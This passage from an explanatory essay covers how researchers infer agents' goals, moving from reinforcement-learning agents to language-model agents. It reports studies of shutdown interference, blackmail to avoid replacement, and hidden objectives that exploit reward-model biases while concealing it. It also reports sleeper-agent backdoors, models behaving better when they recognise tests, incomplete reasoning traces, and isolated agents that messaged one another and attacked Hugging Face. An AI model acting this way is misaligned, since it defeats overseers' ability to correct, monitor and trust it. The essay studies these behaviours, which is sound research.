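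Keramati and Gutkin prove that if later rewards are discounted, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises the total deviation from the set point, with later deviations discounted in the same way. The table shows why the discount matters, using an agent that starts four units from its set point and gets back in three steps by different routes.

| Distance after each step | Total reward without a discount | Total reward with a 10% discount per step |
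|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 4 | 3.24 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 4 | 2.1 |

Without a discount, only the agent's first and last distances from its set point count, so it loses no reward by straying far from the set point in between.

To test a method of finding goals, one person could train a few dozen such agents with different set points, and a second person, who isn't told the set points, could use the method to look for them. Some of the agents should instead get a fixed reward for every meal. These agents have no set point for food, so testing the method on them would measure how often it finds one that isn't there.

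These agents can also present some of the same difficulties as real animals. In the example above, a meal earns a reward of 1 when the agent is short of water and 3 when it has enough. A thirsty agent therefore has less reason to eat, and an investigator who measured only food might think its set point for food had fallen.

Anticipation can also make a set point harder to identify. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned to warm itself in response to the cue, and its temperature also rose above normal when the ethanol was omitted. The set point stayed the same in the simulation, though someone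 who saw only the ninth day might conclude that it had risen.

In the original theory, an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent whose internal state drifts constantly, much as a body uses up food, and which becomes too tired to act after too much effort. The agent therefore has to keep correcting its state, and an investigator can try to find the limit of its corrections.

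Their agent senses only the difference between each variable and its set point. If the designers changed the set point in this calculation, the agent's readings would change at once and it should move to the new value, like a thermostat when someone turns the dial. An agent that sensed its actual food level would have to learn the target during training and store it in its connections, so changing the set point in the reward formula afterwards would not affect it. Training can also fail, so the builders need to confirm that each agent returns to its intended set point before using it to judge a method.

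### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration that a trained agent can pursue something other than its reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carry over to the new levels while its behaviour serves a different goal.

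In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. With so many levels, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that the researchers retrained to seek the coin reached it in 71.70% of levels, so even a coin-seeker may miss it fairly often. The first agent's score was therefore much closer to that of the policy that ignored the coin than to that of the retrained agent. Two of the researchers worked for Aligned AI, a company promoting its own remedy.

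We can read the experiment as a disturbance test that separates two variables. During training, the distance to the coin and the distance to the end of the level were nearly the same, so the agent's success was consistent with reducing either one. Moving the coin changes only the first distance. Langosco and colleagues then separated two further candidate goals by letting the agent walk through the end wall. The table shows how we would expect the agent to behave under each goal.

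| Goal | Coin next to the end wall | Coin in the middle | Coin elsewhere, no barrier at the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Runs to the end | Stops at the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs past the coin | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Runs to the end | Runs past the coin | Goes through the wall |

The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. This is good evidence that the wall isn't its goal, but "keep moving right" isn't a set point, because the agent doesn't stop at any position. The agent could have a goal of getting as far right as possible, or just a habit of pressing the button for right. Testing it on a level where it first has to go left to get further right would help to distinguish these explanations.

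The training method uses an actor, which chooses the agent's actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was highest near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it. An investigator who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop there.

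In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. If it had been regulating its supply of keys to match the number of chests, it would have stopped when it had enough. It behaved more like the robot that gathers as many marbles as possible.

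When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of a level learned to go to coins anywhere. An investigator should therefore look for features that always occurred together in the training levels and test them separately. These features can also be colours and shapes. An agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line went to a yellow gem rather than a red line in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more to it than shape.

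### Redirecting a maze solver

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network of an agent that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese had always been in the top-right corner region. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues tried to predict which it would do in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged. Using three distances between places in the maze, they were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese. Cheese that was closer to the fork in a straight line had more influence on the agent, even when they allowed for the walking distance.

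About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a grid of activity that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found that the activity in 11 of these channels followed the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

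The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation, out of 32,768, at a chosen place on one channel's map. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, but not reliably. In small mazes without cheese, the average probability of each correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the agent would have only about a 1% or 3% chance, respectively, of completing a ten-step route without a wasted move. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

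This edit is more like making a sensor misread than rewriting a stored target. If someone feeds a target-seeking torpedo a false position for the ship, it goes to the wrong place even though its set point hasn't changed. The edited maze agent likewise goes to where the cheese seems to be. The network has no memory from one step to the next, so the researchers had to repeat the edit at every step. In the planarian experiments, by contrast, a brief treatment changed how the worms regenerated for months.

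Mini and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the cheese and the corner attracted the agent. They recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the agent was moving. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if it couldn't see any. Adding the difference, however, didn't make it more likely to go there. Adding a similar pattern for the corner strengthened the corner's pull, but subtracting that pattern didn't weaken it. If either pattern had worked like the dial on a thermostat, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects.

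### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in the following studies carry information from one move to the next and process it several times before each move, so, unlike the maze agent, they could store a plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read such plans from the network's activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, as expected if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

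To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added activity that stood for "never" to the squares of the short route, and activity for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they edited. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns of similar strength worked in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

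These edits changed the agent's route but not its goal, since the researchers counted a success only if every box still ended up on a target. Like the wall between Romeo and Juliet, the edits made the agent find another way to the same place. This is some evidence that the agent's behaviour is directed at getting boxes onto targets rather than at following a fixed sequence of moves. The edits didn't make a lasting change to the plan, because the researchers blocked the short route again at every step.

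In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of this kind makes its plans. They found 59 channels that hold planned movements, most of them for a single direction. If a square is active in a channel for "right", a box on that square will go right. When they repeatedly erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen planning channels lowered it by 41.3%.

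The network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and removes it, so another can replace it. If two paths compete, the more active one suppresses the other. The researchers had trained the agent only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they multiplied the strength of the connections that extend paths by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. That change is closer to raising a gain than to moving a set point, because the agent does the same task over longer distances.

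The study also shows how an inferred goal can predict an agent's moves well without matching anything that guides its choices. The agent loses 0.1 of reward for each step in Sokoban, and it usually takes short routes. An investigator who inferred a reward from its moves would probably include a penalty for each step. But the activity in the planning channels doesn't get weaker as a route gets longer. The agent usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They think the network's critic probably counts the active squares, so it may still take length into account, but the critic doesn't choose the route.

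Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal by its own internal search. Their evidence for the search is strong, because they can trace it through the connections and interfere with it at several points. The evidence for a stored goal is weaker, because the targets stay visible on the board and the connections start a path from anything that looks like a target. If an experimenter edited the network so that an empty square registered as a target, and the agent pushed a box there, she would have changed what the agent senses, as in the maze. To rewrite the goal, she would have to make the agent do something else with the boxes, such as line them up along a wall. The agent should then make that arrangement from different starting positions, and restore it when someone moves a box.

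Taufeeque and colleagues studied one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network. They say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

### Habits and untested situations

Many trained agents may not store a target. A network can learn which action to take in each situation without representing the result, and during training its behaviour may look as purposeful as that of an agent with a stored target. Psychologists have a test for this in animals. In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that moderately trained rats pressed a lever for food less after he had made them associate the food with sickness, while rats with much more training kept pressing. The heavily trained rats seemed to be following a habit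 that no longer depended on the value of the food.

An investigator could do the same with a homeostatic agent by filling its food store to the set point and then offering it a meal. If it eats anyway, it is acting from habit or has a different goal, even if it kept its food level perfectly steady during training. To tell these apart, she could keep filling the store and see whether the agent stops eating at any level.

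The goal an observer attributes to the agent may also depend on which mazes she watches. The maze agent often goes to the cheese when it is close by and to the corner when the cheese is far away. She would probably call it a cheese-seeker in mazes with the cheese near the fork, and a corner-seeker in others. It is more accurate to report both tendencies, and the distance at which the agent switches between them, than to average them into one goal.

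Running more trials makes us more confident only about situations like those tested. The CoinRun agent went through the wall in all 114 trials, so we can be 95% confident that it would do otherwise less than about 3% of the time in similar levels. We can't infer from this what it would do if there were a second coin or a monster beyond the wall. Similarly, a handful of levels with the coin well away from the agent's usual path would have shown that it wasn't heading for the coin, which its success on the 100,000 training levels couldn't show.

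## Finding the goals of language models and the agents built on them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to answer as a helpful character. They turn it into an agent by adding software that connects its output to tools, such as a web browser, and feeds the results back. At each step, the model's input includes the record of everything so far. An investigator can ask such an agent what its goal is, but the answer is more output from the system she is studying, so she has to check it against what the agent does.

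### Which part carries the goal

Suppose a shopping agent always buys the cheapest item. Its training may have favoured thrift, or its instructions may require it. The model may be playing a frugal character or copying its own earlier purchases, or the software may show it only cheap items. The purchases look the same in each case, so the investigator has to change one part and keep the others fixed.

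| Part | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the connection strengths set by training) | Swap in another model | Instructions, character, record and software |
| Instructions | Reverse the stated goal | Model, character, record and software |
| Character | Have the model play someone with other priorities | Model, task, record and software |
| Record | Substitute the earlier steps of another run | Model, instructions, character and software |
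| Software | Change the tools or what they show | Model, instructions, character and record |

If the agent starts buying expensive items after one of these changes, the changed part was helping to produce the goal. The effect of one part may also depend on another, as when a misleading record affects one model but not another. Five parts with two versions each give 32 combinations, and it is worth testing more of them than the five single changes.

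Some systems contain several agents, each with its own role. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent can put its role ahead of the overall task. For example, an agent that checks answers may accept only those beyond doubt, so the system wastes effort on more checks. Someone who treated the whole system as one agent might conclude that it valued certainty over finishing. They could find out where that preference came from by relaxing the checker's instructions.

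### Goal drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before it starts, told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every stock that served one goal worked against the other. The researchers then sent the agents news about successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never directly ordered them to change their goals.

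In this study, "goal drift" means movement away from the assigned goal, scored from 0 to 1. If an agent puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks when nobody is pressuring it and 60% when someone is, its score is 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling them that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The models may have had some preference for low emissions, but the emails in favour of them may just have been more persuasive.

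In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks.

To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues changed the agents' record. When they replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. They took this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. The result is weaker evidence about goals, because an agent that outputs nonsense can't trade and so gets the maximum drift score without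 having adopted profit as its goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A good score on a drift test may therefore be weak evidence of what an agent will do when given a different record.

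They also reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps and left the record unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, so the record influenced their behavior more than the instructions did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason at length before acting.

Some drift looks more like a regulator that corrects too weakly than a moved set point. Several models in Menon and colleagues' study named the right goal and spent new money on the right stocks, but kept the wrong ones they already had. GPT-5 mini did much better once the system prompt specified that the budget included existing holdings, so part of its apparent drift came from unclear instructions. An investigator could test for a moved goal by sending a drifted agent emails in favour of its original goal. An agent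 that had adopted a new goal should resist them, while one that was just easily swayed should drift back.

An agent can also keep its goal but lose track of what the goal refers to. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls this "binding drift", and uses "commitment drift" for cases where the goal itself is no longer in the text the model is reading. If an agent is asked to protect a file and later deletes it, the agent may have lost the goal, or it may be protecting the wrong file. Reminding it only which file was meant should fix the second problem but not the first.

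### Pushing both ways

If an agent resists pressure against one value more than pressure against another, it may hold the first value more strongly. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the other value. The researchers then reversed the roles of the two values.

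GPT-5 mini increasingly broke an instruction to favour speed when the comments argued for security, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. It rarely broke the opposite instruction, to favour security. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also abandoned an instruction to export full user records when comments argued for privacy. By contrast, in a second check that counted only deliberate violations, Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy under pressure but not the usefulness of the data.

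Keeping the same codebase within each pair makes this a better comparison than asking models which value they prefer. But it measures the strength of a value only if the comments are equally persuasive in both directions, and a warning about fines for exposing personal data may be more persuasive than a complaint about lost accuracy. The comments may also change what the agent believes its employer wants, in which case the agent isn't overriding its employer by following them. Repeating the test with comments from someone who has no authority over the code would help to distinguish a change in that belief from a decision to override the employer.

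### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

An agent may fail because it isn't capable of the task or because it doesn't put its abilities to use. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by first measuring how well a model does each part of a task on its own:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

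In one task, a model had to measure blocks with a noisy ruler and build the tallest tower it could from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, so a tower of two random blocks would average 15 centimetres. Suppose that when a model only has to measure the blocks, it does so accurately enough to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, which is 1.8 more than random. If the towers it actually builds average 16.2 centimetres, which is 1.2 more than random, its score is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67.

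Most of the eight models scored below the full mark of 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. The models usually fell short because they measured each block too few times, and every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked similarly across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

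A model with a low score may still have goals. Training may have rewarded short answers, and a model that keeps its answers short will take fewer measurements. Everitt and colleagues scored models only on how well they pursued the goal in the prompt, so we can't tell from their score what a model was pursuing instead.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such competing attractions. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, move through grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. They then added a key that opened nothing. In one kind of grid, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

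In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The agent took the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). If the agent had no reason to prefer either path, we would expect it to take the key about half the time. To be sure that the key drew it to that path, we would need to know how often it took the same path when there was no key on it. The reinforcement-learning agent that collected spare keys learned to do so by training on keys and chests. This model may have picked up a similar tendency from text, where keys are usually worth having.

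Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the network's activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the agent's position and the goal. The agent's moves broadly fitted that map. This helps to distinguish a wrong turn caused by a poor map from one caused by a different goal, though being able to recover a map doesn't prove that the network uses it.

### Preferences over outcomes

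Another approach is to offer a model pairs of outcomes and ask which it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and 23 models. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation, so that:

chance of preferring x to y = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

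Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

The largest models rarely had inconsistent preferences. Their preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x, in under 1% of the triples Mazeika and colleagues sampled, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models were also more decisive, and the researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were disturbing, such as models valuing themselves above humans.

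A model's choice may depend on the wording or the order of the options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) therefore swaps the order and the labels before treating a choice as a preference, and applies the order check to 30 models. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which removes a simple bias toward one position. But a model that always picked the first option would then seem indifferent between all the outcomes, when it was ignoring them.

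Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences hold up after a small change. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still do so when the first outcome gets better. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the last, and had models compare every statement with the same 30 outside statements. On average across 16 model configurations, in 59.5% of comparisons the model's chance of choosing the ladder statement never fell as the statements improved. Yet when the models compared two statements from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

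This is a problem for the idea that models choose according to a single stable utility, but the test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. A pass can also be weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed 80.1% of the time, but only 58% of its ladders showed a statistically significant trend. At least 22% therefore passed without one, perhaps because the ladder statement won or lost at every rung. Coherence didn't rise steadily with model size, since GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning improved the results of all three GPT-5.4 models.

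Even a coherent preference might affect only a model's answers to questions about preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Other models then judged the two versions without knowing which was which.

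| What differed between the two versions | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, although the fitted preferences had predicted 94.4% of the models' other choices. The remaining rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The third row is also a small test of the effect of character, because only the role changed while the model and task stayed the same.

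Harmful outcomes affected the writing even though they used the same kind of made-up sponsor, so a defender of preference studies can't easily dismiss the result by calling such a sponsor a poor incentive. A better defence is that preferences may matter for some behaviour and not for effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. So a preference found by asking questions is a candidate goal, and an investigator has to test it again in each kind of situation she cares about.

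### Holding a variable steady

The tests so far check whether a model pursues a goal, while Pihlakas and Kuriakose's *BioBlue* (2025) tests whether it can stop. The tasks present a few numbers as text over many steps. Some require the model to keep a quantity near a set point. Others involve balancing several objectives, using a resource without exhausting it, or collecting things that become less valuable as they pile up. In the set-point tasks, the simulation sometimes changes the quantity independently of the model, so these tasks include a disturbance test with a known set point.

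*Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about these benchmarks, reports that models could appear to balance their objectives and then switch to maximising one of them, usually without recovering. *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for further work, describes these switches as occasional and says they also occur when a model has several set points to maintain.

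The post suggests that the models are still biased towards unlimited pursuit of a single objective. Alternatively, a model that has taken food several times in a row may take it again because it is copying the earlier steps in its record, as some of Arike and colleagues' agents seemed to do. To test this, an investigator could stop a run just after the flip, delete the earlier steps, and give the model only its instructions and the current numbers. If the model began to regulate again, the record had been causing the excess; if it kept taking more, the weights would be a likelier source. As with Yin's rats, the investigator should look at each run separately and not just at the average.

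### Are models that avoid shutdown protecting themselves?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt didn't tell it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt did.

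This could be a sign of self-preservation, as many people thought, or of a goal to finish the problems, because a shutdown both stops the model and prevents it from finishing them. The changes in the table would help to tell which goal the model has.

| Change | If the model is protecting the task | If the model is protecting its own operation |
|---|---|---|
| Say that allowing shutdown matters more than finishing | Stops interfering | Keeps interfering |
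| Shut down after the last problem | Doesn't interfere | Interferes |
| Cancel the remaining problems but keep the model running | Interferes | Doesn't interfere |
| Say that the model will never run again | No change | Interferes more |

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made the first change by stating clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini then stopped interfering with shutdown altogether. The researchers also read Gemini's reasoning and concluded that it had been trying to complete what it took to be its main task.

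Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade then tested more models and prompts in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Some models still interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, and in some conditions the rate reached 97%. Wording that suggested the model's survival was at stake affected the rate, as we would expect if the goal were self-preservation (see the last row of the table). Oddly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to carry more authority than the user's message.

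The results for o3, o4-mini and Gemini are strong evidence against a drive to keep running that overrides clear instructions, but they don't rule out a weak preference for continuing that yields to a direct order. The effect of survival wording is also ambiguous, because a model trained on many stories about machines fighting for their lives may start to play that part. An investigator could keep the survival wording and assign the model a character who is indifferent to being switched off. If the interference stopped, that would suggest it came from the character rather than from a goal the model has in every role.

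### Audits with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a goal that their investigators didn't know. They trained it to do whatever it believed reward models favour. A reward model is a program that scores another model's answers during training. The team invented 52 biases for these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and taught the language model about them through made-up documents. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases and hide this.

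The model also exploited biases that this later training had left out. That is good evidence of a general objective, because a set of separate habits wouldn't have extended to them. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, one in 90 minutes. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed.

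This suggests that conversation is a poor way to find a concealed goal, though four teams are too few to show how poor. The successful teams also benefited from training documents that explicitly described the biases, which an ordinary model's training data might not include. A goal that nobody intended would leave less obvious traces. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated investigator solved the same puzzle in 13% of its attempts, and that combining findings from many attempts raised this to 42%. An audit needs to include some models with no hidden objective, to catch false alarms.

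### Goals that appear only under rare conditions

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes a model trained to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Someone who tested the model only with 2023 in the prompt could have missed the flaws, no matter how many tests they ran.

If a condition comes up in a fraction p of tests, the chance of missing it in all n tests is:

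(1 − p)ⁿ

If a condition comes up on average once in 10,000 tests, an investigator who runs 10,000 tests has a 37% chance of never meeting it. She would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. These figures hold only if the condition can occur in her tests. If a model changes its behaviour only when it sees a news report that nobody has written yet, the condition can't occur in her tests, and running more of them won't help.

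Someone can also deliberately make a condition practically impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how someone could give a network a hidden behavior that appears only when an input carries a secret digital signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find even one input that triggers that behavior.

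Looking inside the network may work better. Anthropic researchers later found that they could use simple classifiers to detect from a sleeper agent's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. But those models were specially trained to have a trigger, and a goal that arose in ordinary training might be harder to detect.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models' behavior may depend on whether they are being watched. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

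Models tend to behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In one of Anthropic's 2025 experiments, a model could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it said it was being tested. This is only a correlation, because the runs may have differed in other ways. Anthropic found stronger evidence by suppressing activity linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model misbehave somewhat more often in some tests. Without that change, it said it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations in one set.

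A model's ability to recognise tests can distort their results. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 40% of situations it takes to be real and 5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to under 7%. The later version would look safer even though its behaviour in real use was just as bad.

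More runs of the same test won't correct this. Investigators can make tests more realistic, study records of real use, or vary the model's belief that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. None of these is easy. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found Claude Opus 4.6 so often aware of being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

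### Inferring a motive from records

Some investigations begin after the event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

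METR judged that the attack seemed to be motivated primarily by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by a desire to steal the answers, which was one obvious explanation. Records can show what the agents looked for and what reasons they gave, but METR was right to hedge with "seemed" and "primarily" because it was reconstructing a single event, and nobody had varied the possible motives to see which one mattered.

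The two motives are also similar, since an agent that wants a high score could use both the answers and the scoring rules. An experimenter could distinguish them by running similar agents in a sealed copy of the evaluation, giving some a full description of the scorer and others the answers. If METR is right, the description should reduce attempts to get out more than the answers do.

Where we draw the boundary of the system matters here too, because the agents exchange so many messages that a few agents may have supplied the goal while the rest followed. Replacing the shared messages with neutral ones would show how many agents pursue the same goal on their own.

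The agents' reasoning is useful evidence, but it may be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and identified the cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. If the agents' recorded reasoning was similarly incomplete, a motive missing from it could still have influenced the attack.

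## Whether regulation is enough for having a goal

A working thermostat passes the main tests for regulation, but researchers can still disagree about whether it has a goal. Some think a goal also requires a certain kind of history, a life to maintain, or a desire.

### Judging goals by what they help people do

Levin and Resnik think regulation is enough, at least for a simple goal. In their view, a system has a goal whenever control theory or behavioural science helps people predict and control it. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and list 26 characteristics associated with intelligence, from persistence to morality. A thermostat has only a few of these, while an adult human may have all of them.

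They also want talk of goals to lead to discoveries, since a result can usually be explained in chemical terms once someone has found it. It can take decades to see whether an approach is fruitful, so as a quicker sign they suggest how much an intervention achieves for the effort and information it takes. In one of their examples, a 24-hour treatment led a vertebrate's leg to regrow over a year and a half. Nobody had to direct the individual cells, so the tissue must have organized most of the regrowth itself. But a small intervention can also have a large effect on something without a goal, as when a match burns down a forest. To show that the leg had a set point, the researchers would need to disturb its growth and see whether the tissue corrected for the disturbance.

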